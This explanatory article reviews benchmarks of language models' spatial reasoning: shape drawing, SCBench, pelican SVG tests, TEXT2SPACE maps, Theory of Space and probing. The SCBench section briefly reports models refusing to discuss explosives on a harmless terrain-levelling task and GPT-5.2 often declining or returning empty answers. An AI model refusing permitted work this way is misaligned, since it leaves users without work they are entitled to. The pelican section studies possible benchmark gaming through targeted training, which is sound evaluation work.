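In the copying task, the prompt gives the position, size and colour of every shape. For example, it specifies a red circle with a radius of 10 cells, centred at row 12, column 12, without mentioning that the circle is a sun, so the model can't rely on a remembered drawing of one. In the composing task, the model must choose the positions and sizes itself. Prompts range from single patterns to recognisable objects, such as a sitting cat, and arrangements, such as a large teal hexagon with a smaller white one inside it.

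A program scored the copies by averaging the IoU of the parts, as in the example with two squares. Two small image-reading models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, scored the compositions from 0 to 5. The last column of the table shows how much the composition score rose when the tested models wrote SVG instead.

| Model | Copying, mean IoU | Composing, Qwen judge | Composing, InternVL judge | Gain from SVG |
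|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 32B | 0.993 | 3.57 | 4.33 | +0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.994 | 3.44 | 4.17 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.995 | 3.30 | 4.13 | +0.15 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.992 | 2.92 | 3.83 | +0.26 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.991 | 2.87 | 3.74 | +0.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.980 | 2.41 | 3.32 | +0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.929 | 2.03 | 3.12 | +0.51 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 0.984 | 1.75 | 2.87 | +0.76 |

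The median copying score was a perfect 1.0 for every model, while placing the right shapes at random averaged 0.07. The 145 pictures may have been easy, because they came from drawings that two models had already made successfully, so Nedungadi and colleagues built 100 harder ones, with up to 16 shapes, tiny details and no gaps between neighbours. They tested only two models on these, and one of them, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, averaged 1.000 at all five levels of difficulty.

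The one clear drop came on a set of 13 icons, where the average score was 0.90. Both models copied eight of the icons perfectly but averaged 0.731 on the other five, which contained outline shapes such as scissor handles. The canvas could draw outlines, but the instructions explained only filled shapes, so the models drew solid discs. A tester who saw only the overall average might have blamed the models instead of the instructions.

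Nedungadi and colleagues conclude that the models differ in how well they compose pictures, not in how well they write code. CodeLlama 34B is good evidence for this, since it copied almost perfectly but came last at composing. Depending on the type of prompt, 12% to 27% of its compositions were nearly uniform blocks of colour.

But composing a picture of a cat also requires knowing what a cat looks like. The Qwen judge gave the models an average of 2.45 for recognisable objects and 2.69 for arrangements of several elements, although Nedungadi and colleagues had expected the arrangements to be harder. They suspect that 24 by 24 cells are too few for a recognisable cat. Either problem could lower the score, so a low composing score doesn't necessarily mean that a model puts things in the wrong place.

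### How far to trust the judges

The two judges ranked the eight models in the same order, but one judge, InternVL3-8B, gave scores about 0.9 points higher on average. With the pass mark at 3.0, three models pass according to one judge and seven according to the other. The judges' scores for individual pictures correlated only moderately (0.43 to 0.54), so they are better for comparing models than for deciding whether a particular drawing is good.

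Each judge gave five marks, one of them for spatial accuracy. For GLM-4 32B, the Qwen judge's averages were 3.60 for spatial accuracy, 3.57 for shape, 3.57 for completeness and 3.56 for overall match. These four marks were just as close together for the other models, and only the colour mark differed much from the rest. The judge seems to have based all four on its general impression, so the spatial mark is weak evidence about position in particular.

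To check the judges, two people each compared 350 pairs of pictures and chose the better one or called it a tie. They gave the same answer for 247 pairs (70.6%), slightly below the usual minimum level of agreement for even tentative conclusions. In 126 pairs, both people preferred the same picture. The Qwen judge gave the two pictures different scores in 74 of those pairs, and it scored the picture they preferred higher in 61 (82.4%). The InternVL judge matched their preference in 46 of 60 (76.7%).

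The judges' choices therefore match people's preferences to some extent, at least when the choice is clear. The check is weaker evidence for the ranking of the models, because only 60 pairs were designed to compare one model with another. Those pairs always used the same two Qwen models, and only 21 produced an agreed preference.

### Why SVG drawings score higher

Some of the gain from SVG came from sharper rendering. In the raw comparison, SVG drawings scored 0.49 points higher than canvas drawings. When Nedungadi and colleagues redrew the SVG files at 24 by 24 cells, the gain fell to 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.47). The remaining gain has two plausible explanations.

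SVG may be a better medium for composing pictures. The SVG prompt allowed ellipses, free curves, and groups that a model can move or rotate as a unit. The canvas had none of these, so a model drawing a cat's tail on it had to build the curve from straight lines or single cells.

The models may also be recalling SVG drawings from their training data. Public code contains a great deal of SVG, and a model trained on hundreds of SVG cats can reuse their proportions without working out where the ears should go. Nedungadi and colleagues favour this explanation and suggest that CodeLlama 34B gained the most because its training included more SVG, though they don't have the training data to confirm it.

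The copying results rule out one version of the second explanation, that the models had trouble with the syntax of the unfamiliar commands. The models used those commands almost perfectly when they were told what to draw. If familiarity helped, it probably helped with placing things.

A tester could separate the two explanations by giving SVG's shapes invented names, as Cohn and Blackwell did with the relations in RCC-8, and defining those names in the prompt. If the gain remained after the renaming, that would suggest it came from the medium; if it disappeared, memory would be the likelier source. Until someone runs this test, an SVG score is fair evidence that a model can draw in SVG but weaker evidence that it can plan a layout.

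### Building and planning under several rules

Nedungadi and colleagues tested small models on pictures with few strict rules. SCBench, the benchmark by Vira and Harris that includes the cube puzzle, gives much larger models 285 problems with exact rules. They belong to 22 tasks in three groups:

- Inference problems ask for facts that follow from the given geometry, such as which regions of a divided square touch.
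- Construction problems ask for an object or arrangement. In one, the model has to hide a crowd of up to 200 people behind a building so that a sniper can't see any of them.
- Planning problems ask for actions that change the scene, such as digging and piling up rock so that rain collects in three lakes at different heights.

Programs and physics simulations score the results, and half the tasks give partial credit. Each model attempted every problem once without tools and once with a Python interpreter and web search. The arrows in the table show the change from the first attempt to the second.

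| Group | Problems | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 75 | 49.3% → 56.0% | 81.3% → 74.6% | 74.7% → 70.7% |
| Construction | 171 | 30.2% → 34.5% | 51.4% → 63.7% | 51.9% → 66.9% |
| Planning | 39 | 27.5% → 19.7% | 39.0% → 62.6% | 50.0% → 41.7% |
| All | 285 | 34.9% → 38.1% | 57.6% → 66.4% | 57.6% → 64.4% |

Without tools, all three models did best on inference and worst on planning, which Vira and Harris take as a real gradient in difficulty. The drop from inference to construction is large for every model, but the drop from construction to planning depends on a single task, Terrain Levelling. In this task, the model plans a series of explosions to flatten a hilly site, and a simulation works out where the rocks roll. All three models scored zero on its nine problems. They couldn't run the simulation, and refusing to discuss explosives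 also counted as zero. Without this task, the planning scores would be 35.8% for Sonnet, 50.7% for Gemini and 65.0% for GPT-5.2, and Sonnet and GPT-5.2 would do better at planning than at construction.

The gains from tools are just as uneven. Much of the improvement in construction came from Delaunay triangulation, which joins a set of points into triangles so that the circle through any triangle's corners has no other point inside it. A standard Python library does this with one command, and the models' scores on these problems rose from between 4% and 16% to between 40% and 64%. With the 25 triangulation problems left out, tools lowered Sonnet's construction score by about five points but still raised the other two models' scores.

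Gemini's drop on inference came entirely from one task with ten problems, where it solved all ten without tools and five with them. With only one attempt per problem, some changes of this size could be due to chance.

Writing code also doesn't guarantee that a model checks every rule. In one task, the model designs a maze on a grid of heights from 0 to 9. The maze must have exactly one solution, and no height may fill more than 30% of the cells. Vira and Harris found that models usually wrote a program to generate the maze but didn't test the result. They often filled the unused cells with 9s to block shortcuts, which broke the 30% rule.

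### More tokens and the kinds of failure

For the inference problems, Vira and Harris also varied the number of tokens each answer could use, including hidden reasoning. GPT-5.2 scored 4% with 1,024 tokens, 76% with 32,768 and 73% with 65,536, a final drop of only two or three problems. Sonnet 4.5 rose from 12% to 55% and then stayed level when the limit doubled. Short limits can therefore make a good model look incompetent, as they did in FloorplanQA, but raising the limit eventually stops helping.

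This result may not apply to construction, where the answer can be very long. One task is to build a hollow dome of Lego bricks, and a valid example uses 1,524 bricks. At roughly 20 tokens per brick, writing out the list would take about 30,000 tokens, not counting any reasoning. The best score on this task without tools was 0.2%.

Vira and Harris say that models mainly fail by getting parts of an arrangement right without making the whole consistent. In one problem, two straight cuts must divide a square into particular shapes. A model reasoned correctly about the number of pieces and placed valid cuts, but one piece had four sides where the problem required five. In the crowd problem, models often found good positions for two people and repeated the pattern without checking that everyone stayed hidden.

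The statistics behind this claim are less convincing than the examples. Another language model, GPT-5.2-chat, assigned one of five labels to every attempt that scored below 0.6. It labeled 68% of Sonnet's failures without tools "local-only", which was also the most common label for Gemini. But it labeled 68% of GPT-5.2's failures "evasion", meaning that GPT-5.2 declined the task or returned an empty answer. With tools, both figures fell to 44%.

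The labelling model also didn't always have to judge local correctness. For triangulation, its instructions associated many missing or extra triangles with "local-only" and one or a few with "near-miss". Triangles drawn at random would have many mistakes, so they could receive the same label as a careful solution that fails to fit together. Counting how many of the submitted triangles satisfy the circle rule would show whether the solution was locally sound, without relying on a model's judgement.

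### Unicorns and pelicans

The best-known drawing tests are informal. Nedungadi and colleagues recall that in 2023 GPT-4 drew a recognisable unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in typeset documents. *Controllable Text-to-Image Generation with GPT-4* (2023) reported that GPT-4's TikZ sketches followed spatial instructions better than those of GPT-3.5, which tended to leave out objects or details. In *Unicorn-Test*, a programmer known as brsolo collects unicorns from open models, all drawn from the prompt "Draw a unicorn in TikZ". According to the project page, this is "not a good test", but nobody games it deliberately because it is too silly.

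*Pelicans on a bicycle* (2024), by the programmer Simon Willison, introduced a similar test with the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". Willison chose the subject partly because the training data was unlikely to contain an SVG file of it. The first 16 models he tested drew crude shapes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's bicycle, for example, was two circles joined by a triangle.

The prompt sets a real layout problem. The frame has to reach both wheels, and the pelican's feet have to reach the pedals, with one leg on each side of the frame. SVG paints shapes in the order the file lists them, so the far leg has to come before the frame and the near leg after it. A model that draws the whole bicycle and then the whole pelican puts both legs on the near side, even if every coordinate is right.

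In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (November 2025), Willison still found the best models' attempts "laughably awful", although GPT-5's bicycle had all the right parts. In *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* (September 2026), Willison judged GPT-6 Astra's pelicans much better than those of GPT-5.6, but the legs were reliably on both sides of the frame only at maximum reasoning effort. In October 2026 reviews, Willison praised Gemini 4 Argon's accurate bicycle, with a foot on either side of the frame, while Kimi K3.1 Pro got the frame right but put both legs on one side. More reasoning did not always help. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 drew a good pelican at its second-highest setting, but at the highest it used up 128,000 tokens without producing a picture.

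The pelican test is a weak measure of spatial ability because it uses one prompt and one person judges the results by taste. For a while, more useful models did tend to draw better pelicans. But in April 2026, in *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican*, Willison preferred the drawing by a small model running on a laptop to the one by Claude Opus 4.7. Willison doubted that the small model was more capable overall and concluded that the quality of a model's pelican no longer indicated how useful the model was.

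### Checking whether models have trained on the test

Developers have a reason to train models for a famous test. The usual way to check for this is to change the question in a way that shouldn't matter to a model with the underlying skill. After the surprise in April, Willison tried a prompt he had held back for this purpose, a flamingo riding a unicycle, and again preferred the small model's drawing. This is evidence against special training on pelicans, but it is only one comparison, and his preference rested partly on an amusing code comment about the flamingo's sunglasses.

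In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) made the check systematic by combining eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts. Seven models drew each prompt three times, for 1,008 drawings. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored the animal, the vehicle and the action from 1 to 5. In a post with the same title, Willison (2026) praised the study and called the earlier checks random spot checks.

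Pelicans ranked sixth out of eight animals, bicycles fifth out of six vehicles, and pelicans on bicycles 42nd out of 48 combinations. These low ranks don't rule out special training on pelicans riding bicycles, because bicycles are harder to draw than skateboards, and a model could train on them and still draw them badly. Castillo therefore compared each developer's model with the average of all seven on the same combinations. If a model scored 0.3 points above average on most combinations but 0.9 above average on pelicans riding bicycles, the extra 0.6 would suggest special training, however hard that combination is to draw.

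Castillo made three such estimates for each model: one for pelicans on any vehicle, one for bicycles with any rider, and one for the exact combination. Only one of the 21 estimates was statistically significant, an advantage of 0.27 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash on bicycles. With 21 tests at the 5% level, we would expect about one significant result by chance. The largest advantage on the exact combination was 0.35 points, for GLM-5.2, which could also be due to chance.

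All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, which was true of no other combination. This is another hint of memorisation, but 78% of all the pelicans and 81% of all the animals on bicycles faced right, and several other combinations came close to 21 out of 21.

The study is good evidence that none of the seven developers gained a large, unique advantage from training on the pelican. It could easily have missed a small one, because the margins of error averaged about 0.6 points. If all the developers had trained on the pelican to a similar extent, their shared gain would have looked like a sign that the drawing was easy. A large shared gain is less likely, though, because pelicans scored between two similar birds, below herons and above flamingos.

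Castillo also notes that the method can't detect training on SVG drawings in general, which would improve all 48 combinations together. Willison says that Google is the only developer known to have invested in SVG specifically. Such training is fine for someone who wants illustrations, because the skill is real, but for someone testing whether a model can plan a layout, it creates the same problem as the SVG gain in AM-Bench. Castillo's grid controls for memorised subjects, and AM-Bench's invented commands control for familiarity with the format. A tester could combine the two by running the 48 prompts with those commands on a finer canvas.

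## Comparing a model's words with the layout it draws

A model that draws a bad layout may have misread the description, worked out the wrong positions, or worked out the right positions and drawn them badly, and the drawing alone doesn't show which. A tester can narrow down the cause by asking for both an answer in words and an explicit map of the same scene, such as a character grid or a list of coordinates. A program then checks each against the correct layout and against the other.

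In one scene from TEXT2SPACE, a dataset that Huang and colleagues released in April 2026, B and C are both to the lower right of A. C is directly below B, and D is directly to the right of B. The question is where C is horizontally relative to D. A correct map looks like this, and the right answer is "left":

```
A . .
. B D
. C .
```

There are four possible outcomes:

| Answer | Map | Likely explanation | Other explanations |
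|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model worked out the relation and can express it both ways | A lucky guess, or a map with mistakes elsewhere |
| Right | Wrong | The model answered from the sentences without working out a full layout | A slip in drawing, or a lucky guess |
| Wrong | Right | The model placed the objects correctly but misread its map | It gave D's position relative to C instead |
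| Wrong | Wrong | The model misunderstood the description | The model and the tester follow different conventions |

If the answer and the map are both wrong, it helps to know whether they match. A model that wrongly puts C to the right of D in both probably made a single mistake before it wrote either.

### Reading, drawing and answering

TEXT2SPACE has 20,000 scenes, each with two to eight lettered objects. Huang and colleagues tested models on 1,000 of these scenes. The descriptions mix ordinary words, compass directions and clock positions. About half of the questions ask for a relation that the description states outright. Guessing among the possible answers to each question would score about 26%.

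All six models were better at describing grids than at drawing them. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 72.5% on describing and 53.6% on drawing. The next table compares how well each model drew maps with how well it answered questions.

| Model | Drawing a map | Answering from the description | Answering after drawing its own map | Answering with the correct map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 44.0% | 93.3% | 91.9% | 97.0% |
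| GPT-4.1 | 53.6% | 85.8% | 83.8% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46.0% | 84.8% | 82.3% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.2% | 75.0% | 66.6% | 83.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.9% | 71.7% | 66.9% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.1% | 42.0% | 36.7% | 55.5% |

Every model did better when given the correct map and worse after drawing its own. GPT-4.1's score dropped by two points, which could be chance, but it fell further, to 81.0%, when the model drew the map in one reply and answered in the next. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models can use a map but can't yet draw one well enough to improve their answers.

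People also scored higher with maps. Eleven volunteers averaged 87% with descriptions alone and 98% with descriptions and grids. But they all answered the description-only questions first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

The drawing scores are low partly because of the scoring method. Huang and colleagues describe the map score as the share of correct relations in one place and the share of correct layouts in another, but the second description fits the results better. In one run, GPT-OSS-20B's map score was 38.9%, yet its maps had the right relation between the two objects in the question at least 73% of the time. That gap would be odd if the score counted single relations.

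A map counts as correct only if every relation in it is right, so even a low error rate per relation can spoil many maps. The test descriptions contain an average of 6.3 relations. A model that drew each relation correctly 91% of the time, with independent errors, would get about 55% of its maps completely right, which is close to GPT-4.1's score. GPT-4.1's actual accuracy per relation may be lower than 91%, because one misplaced object can make several relations wrong. Even so, it may draw relations nearly as accurately as it answers questions about them.

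The comparison between reading and drawing is also uneven, because a model that draws a grid has to satisfy every relation in someone else's description, while one that describes a grid chooses which relations to mention and the scoring program accepts the description if they are all true.

The grid format adds its own difficulties. The prompt requires diagonal neighbours to be one cell apart. In the scene above, B and C are both to the lower right of A, so this rule would put them in the same cell, although C must be below B. In the published solution, C is two rows down, which breaks the rule. The model also has to write the grid as a single line of JSON, with codes for the line breaks, so the columns don't line up in its output.

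Even cell borders affect accuracy. When Qwen3-30B answered questions from grids alone, it got 83.2% right if the cells had borders made of plain keyboard characters and 76.8% if they had none.

### When the answer and the map agree

To measure agreement, a program finds the two objects from the question in the model's map, works out the relation between them, and compares it with the model's answer. The comparison doesn't require an answer key, so a tester can use it on new scenes. The table shows the results when models gave an answer and then drew a map in the same reply. The last column can be calculated from the other figures and each model's overall accuracy.

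| Model | Answer and map agree | Answers right when they agree | Answers right when they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.9% | 97.0% | 86% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.8% | 95.0% | 61% |
| Llama-3-70B | 65.2% | 87.6% | 40% |
| Qwen3-30B | 46.1% | 88.5% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0% | 65.2% | 37% |

When a model's answer matches the map it draws, the answer is more likely to be right, because two separate mistakes rarely match. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and the model's answer is right 80% of the time and its map 70% of the time. If the errors are independent, both are right in 56% of cases and both are wrong in 6%. Since there are only two possible wrong answers, the errors match about half the time, or in 3% of cases. The answer and map therefore agree in 59% of cases, and the answer is right in 56 of those 59, or 95%.

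Errors in a model's words and in its drawing aren't fully independent. A model that misunderstands "at four o'clock" will make the same mistake in both, and so might one that relies on an object's name, as in the swapped-label test. Hard scenes also produce more mistakes of every kind, so agreement is partly a sign that the scene was easy.

For GPT-OSS-20B, the answer and the map gave the same correct relation between the two objects in 73.6% of cases and the same wrong one in 2.3%. The answer was right and the map wrong in 20.7%. In the remaining 3.4%, the answer was wrong and the map showed a different relation, which may or may not have been right. When the two differed, the map was usually the one that was wrong. A tester who treated every disagreement as a wrong answer would wrongly reject 20.7% of the answers and miss the 2.3% that were wrong but matched the map.

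More agreement between a model's answers and its maps doesn't always make the answers more reliable. When models drew the map in one reply and answered in the next, all five gave answers that matched their maps more often than when they did both in one reply, but those matching answers were less reliable. For Qwen3-235B, agreement rose from 72.5% to 78.4%, while accuracy on the matching answers fell from 89.9% to 84.1%. The models had probably begun to copy answers from their maps, including the mistakes. Asking for the answer and the map in separate conversations would keep the check independent.

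The check also covers only the two objects in the question. Even if the answer matches the map for C and D, the map could still have A in the wrong place. To check the rest of the map without an answer key, a tester needs a program that compares the map with every sentence in the description.

Rajpal and colleagues use other checks that need no answer key. They ask the model which sentences support its answer, then test whether it gives the same answer from those sentences alone and responds "I don't know" when they are removed. They also reword the sentences and reverse the question. If C is to the left of D, for example, the model should answer that D is to the right of C. These checks reveal unstable answers, but they focus on the sentences the model cites, while a map also shows where the model puts everything else.

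### Training a model to draw

Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-30B on 4,000 examples. One version learned to draw grids from descriptions, one learned to describe grids, and one learned both. The table gives each version's drawing score and its accuracy on written questions, which it answered without drawing anything. The last three columns show results on tests from outside TEXT2SPACE.

| Training | Drawing | TEXT2SPACE questions | StepGame | bAbI task 19 | SPARTQA |
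|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 75.0% | 54.9% | 17.8% | 26.5% |
| Drawing | 67.9% | 82.2% | 64.8% | 34.8% | 69.8% |
| Describing | 24.1% | 73.7% | 48.8% | 28.5% | 70.7% |
| Both | 64.6% | 82.7% | 63.3% | 38.4% | 75.5% |

Training the model to draw layouts improved its answers on all four tests, while training it to describe the same layouts lowered its scores on TEXT2SPACE and StepGame. Huang and colleagues conclude that drawing layouts teaches a model spatial understanding that carries over to other tasks.

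The StepGame result is the best evidence for this, because the two kinds of training had opposite effects. SPARTQA is much weaker evidence, since describing grids helped as much as drawing them. A jump of more than 40 points after so little training may mean the model learned to give short answers in the expected form. Training another copy on short non-spatial answers would test this explanation.

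Practice at reading descriptions could also explain the benefit of drawing. A model learning to draw has to interpret thousands of descriptions, while a model learning to describe grids reads grids and writes the descriptions. The test questions come with descriptions, so the model that learned to draw has had more relevant practice. Huang and colleagues could separate the two effects by training a model to turn descriptions into simple lists of relations. If that helped as much as learning to draw, drawing wouldn't be the cause.

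Drawing before answering still didn't help much after the training. The version that had practised drawing scored 79.1% when it drew first and 82.2% when it didn't. The version trained on both tasks gained 0.4 percentage points from drawing first. This doesn't support Huang and colleagues' claim that the improved maps help the models reason. Training did increase how often the answers and maps agreed, from 46.1% to 73.2% for the version that had practised drawing.

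### Rebuilding a scene from captions

SiT-Bench, Guo and colleagues' benchmark of rooms, streets and robot arms, includes a harder mapping task. In 100 of its 3,892 questions, the model reads captions describing a scene from several sides and has to produce a map of the whole scene. The results, published in July 2026, look very poor. Gemini 3 Flash, which had the best overall score on the benchmark, scored 8.3% on the maps.

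However, people scored only 26.8% on the maps, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that someone misunderstood the scene. SiT-Bench also has multiple-choice questions about scene layout, taken from the same source as the maps.

| | Layout questions | Maps | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.0% | 26.8% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.5% | 8.3% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13.5% | 3.3% | 37.1% |
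| GPT-4o | 11.5% | 3.6% | 45.7% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | – | 27.3% |

People scored 53 points lower on maps than on multiple-choice questions, and Gemini scored 36 points lower. Most of what makes the map scores so low therefore affects people too. People still scored three times as high as Gemini on the maps, but they were told to study the images, while the models received only captions.

The layout questions reveal a weakness. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored well below chance on them, so they must have favored particular wrong answers. In one example, the first caption describes a waist bag in front of a window, and the question asks what is behind the viewer. The correct answer is a plush toy, which appears in the caption from the opposite side. Qwen3-8B chose the window, but a correct map of the four sides would have ruled that out because the window is behind the bag, not behind the viewer.

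Guo and colleagues ran eight models with and without a reasoning mode. Reasoning raised the overall score of seven models but lowered the map score of all eight, in two cases to zero. The models may have stopped producing maps in the required form, or run out of tokens before finishing them. Reasoning is unlikely to have destroyed their grasp of layout if it helped with most spatial questions. But five of the eight also got worse at counting objects across several views, so the format may not be the whole explanation.

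Guo and colleagues score the maps by matching the model's JSON output with the reference. Scores of this kind depend heavily on how near misses are treated. Suppose four objects each stand 5 m from a starting point, and a model's map puts all of them 1 m too far east. Every direction and distance between the objects is right, but a scorer that requires exact coordinates would give the map zero.

A tester can find out how much of a low score comes from such rules by separately reporting how many replies the program could read, how many objects the maps included, how many pairwise relations were right, and how close the positions were to the correct ones.

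### Maps written during exploration

*Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that gives credit for near misses. The benchmark places a model in three connected rooms with 12 objects. The model can turn, look around or go to an object it can see. In the text version, it receives rough observations, such as that a chair is near (within two units) and to the front left. After each step, it writes a JSON map with the position and facing direction of every object it has seen. It measures positions from its starting point, so the frame of reference is unambiguous.

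The score for the final map is the average of three parts. Two are the share of correct directions between pairs of objects and the share of objects facing the right way. The third, for position, is:

(*K*/*N*) × *e*^(−RMSE/*L*)

*K* is the number of objects on the model's map, and *N* is the number in the scene. RMSE, the root mean square error, is a kind of average distance between the mapped and true positions that gives extra weight to large errors. *L* is the same kind of average for the objects' distances from the starting point.

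For the map that was 1 m too far east, the error is 1 and *L* is 5, so the position score is *e*^(−0.2), or 0.82. If the facing directions are right, the other two parts are both 1 and the overall score is 0.94, compared with zero under exact matching.

GPT-5.2's final maps scored 80.0% with text-only input and 32.2% with pictures, while Gemini 3 Pro's scored 81.4% and 52.1%. In an article about the benchmark, Stanford AI Lab presents these maps as a way to check whether a model understands a space, not just whether its answers are right.

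Much of the shortfall in the text version came from poor exploration. In a separate task, the models gave the coordinates of every object. GPT-5.2 scored 77.9% after exploring on its own but 96.3% when it read observations from a program that chose moves to determine every object's position. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 81.0% to 86.2%. GPT-5.2 could evidently write a good map from text once it had enough information. Its result is much better than any in TEXT2SPACE, but GPT-5.2 is a newer model, and it wrote coordinates instead of a grid and got credit for close answers.

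The model redraws its map after every step, so a tester can also see when mistakes appear. In the text version, in about a third of the checks on objects already seen, the model placed them less accurately than it had at the previous step, although nothing in the rooms had moved. The check counts any loss of accuracy, so some of these changes may have been trivial.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues moved or turned four of the objects after the model had finished exploring, then let it explore again. With text-only input, GPT-5.2 scored 98.4% at identifying which objects had moved, but only 69.7% on its new positions for the changed objects. A tester who asked only which objects had moved would have missed this imprecise placement, and one who looked only at the map might have concluded that the model hadn't detected the move.

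### Answering without a map

Zhang and colleagues also gave the models the correct map before asking questions, and accuracy rose to about 95%. When the models wrote their own map first, accuracy fell slightly, as it did in TEXT2SPACE. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal picture of the rooms is richer than the map it writes.

The models may not have needed a complete picture to answer the questions. Their earlier observations were still in the prompt, so they could combine the few that mattered. In the scene with four letters, a model can work out that C is to the left of D from the facts that C is directly below B and D is directly to the right of B. It doesn't need to know where A is. The evidence about models' internal representations is also mixed. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) found in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* that models mainly store links between pairs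 and combine them when a question requires it. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that what a model encodes depends on the format of the task.

A model may therefore answer correctly without having a hidden map, or draw a scene badly despite understanding it. In TEXT2SPACE, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3-70B both scored 44% on drawing, but GPT-OSS-20B scored 22 percentage points higher on the questions. People show a similar gap between understanding and drawing. In the text version of Theory of Space, three people averaged 86.7% across all the tasks but only 66.6% at giving coordinates for every object. With tools such as protractors and compasses, they scored 100% on the coordinates, so they had evidently understood the observations but couldn't turn them into exact positions unaided.

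With text-only input, a model's map score still correlated with its score on the questions, at 0.42 for GPT-5.2 and 0.47 for Gemini 3 Pro. Squaring these correlations shows that differences in map quality account for only about a fifth of the variation in question scores. A poor map is therefore worth investigating, but map quality isn't enough to predict how well the model will answer questions about a particular room.

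In design work, the user needs the layout itself, so a correct answer about it isn't enough. A model could correctly answer that the desk is to the right of the bed and still produce a room where they overlap. But the model doesn't have to do the drawing, because a program can draw a layout from coordinates without any errors. The small models in AM-Bench also copied pictures almost perfectly when they had the coordinates.

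A tester can therefore ask the model for coordinates and have a program draw the grid. If the coordinates are right but the model's own grid is wrong, the model made its error in drawing. Rajpal and colleagues also had a program place the objects. Answering from the program's grids instead of the sentences raised accuracy by up to 42% on StepGame, but by no more than 5% on ReSQ, a set of human-written descriptions whose questions require at most two steps.

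## Looking for a spatial representation inside the model

A model's answers and its maps can disagree, so neither reliably shows what the model has inferred. Researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes for each token as it processes text. A language model usually has a few dozen layers, which revise these numbers in turn. If the numbers change in a regular way as a desk's described position in a room changes, a simple formula, called a probe, should be able to recover that position from them.

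### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model keeps track of a desk. The work has three steps:

1. Write many descriptions of rooms with the desk in known positions, give each one to the model, and save the activations for one token at one layer.
2. Use most of the rooms to find the weights that best turn activations into positions.
3. Apply those weights to the remaining rooms and compare the predicted positions with the true ones.

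The second step is usually a least-squares fit:

*Ŵ* = the *W* that minimises ‖*Y* − *AW*‖²

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *A* | The activations, with one row for each room and one column for each activation |
| *Y* | The true positions, with one row for each room and columns for *x* and *y* |
| *W* | The weights, with one row for each activation and columns for *x* and *y* |
| *AW* | The positions that the weights predict |
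| ‖ ‖² | The sum of the squares of all the entries, here the total squared error |
| *Ŵ* | The best weights |

For example, suppose a model has only two activations. In three rooms they are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the desk is at *x* = 2.0, 0.5 and 2.5 m respectively. A probe with weights 2.0 and 0.5 fits all three rooms exactly. If the activations in a new room are (0.5, 2), the probe predicts 0.5 × 2.0 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.0 m.

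The third step is essential because real models have thousands of activations per token. With 145 rooms and 4,096 activations, a linear formula can almost always match every position exactly, even if the positions are random. Researchers often reduce this problem by adding a penalty for large weights, *λ*‖*W*‖², where *λ* sets the penalty's strength. The best weights are then (*A*ᵀ*A* + *λI*)⁻¹*A*ᵀ*Y*, where *A*ᵀ is *A* with its rows and columns swapped and *I* is the identity matrix.

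The usual score is R², the share of the variation in position that the probe predicts. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always guesses the average position scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0.

### Why a probe can succeed without the model's help

A high probe score shows that a formula can compute positions from the model's activations, but the model itself may never compute them. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) gives the example of a model that records only which country each city is in. A probe trained on latitudes and longitudes could learn a position for each country and produce a decent world map, even though the model had no map.

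One check measures how much a probe can learn by memorising. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gives each word a random label and trains the probe to predict it. The model is unlikely to encode these labels, so the probe has to learn them itself. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of 5 points, so its 95% is weak evidence that the model encodes the real labels.

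*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these controls are too unlike real language, because the best way to solve them is pure memorisation. For layouts, a tester can instead pair each room's activations with another room's positions. A probe that still predicts positions in unseen rooms must be exploiting a flaw in the test. Comparing the model with an untrained copy is also useful, because even random weights preserve some information about the input.

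Another remedy is to limit what the probe can learn. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, at least for identifying parts of speech. Researchers can also use principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the few directions in which the activations vary most.

None of these checks shows that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers change the activations that encode, for example, the desk's position and see whether the model's answers about the desk change to match.

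### A board recovered from a list of moves

The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello, a game on an 8 × 8 board. Placing a disc flips any opposing discs trapped in a line between it and another disc of the same colour. The colour of the disc on a square can therefore depend on many earlier moves, and a list of moves doesn't include it.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on lists of legal moves from 20 million random Othello games. The network received no rules and no picture of the board, but only 0.01% of its top predictions for the next move were illegal. The error rate was still only 0.02% when the training games left out one of the four possible opening moves, so the network hadn't just memorised games.

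The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table shows the lowest error rate across all layers.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

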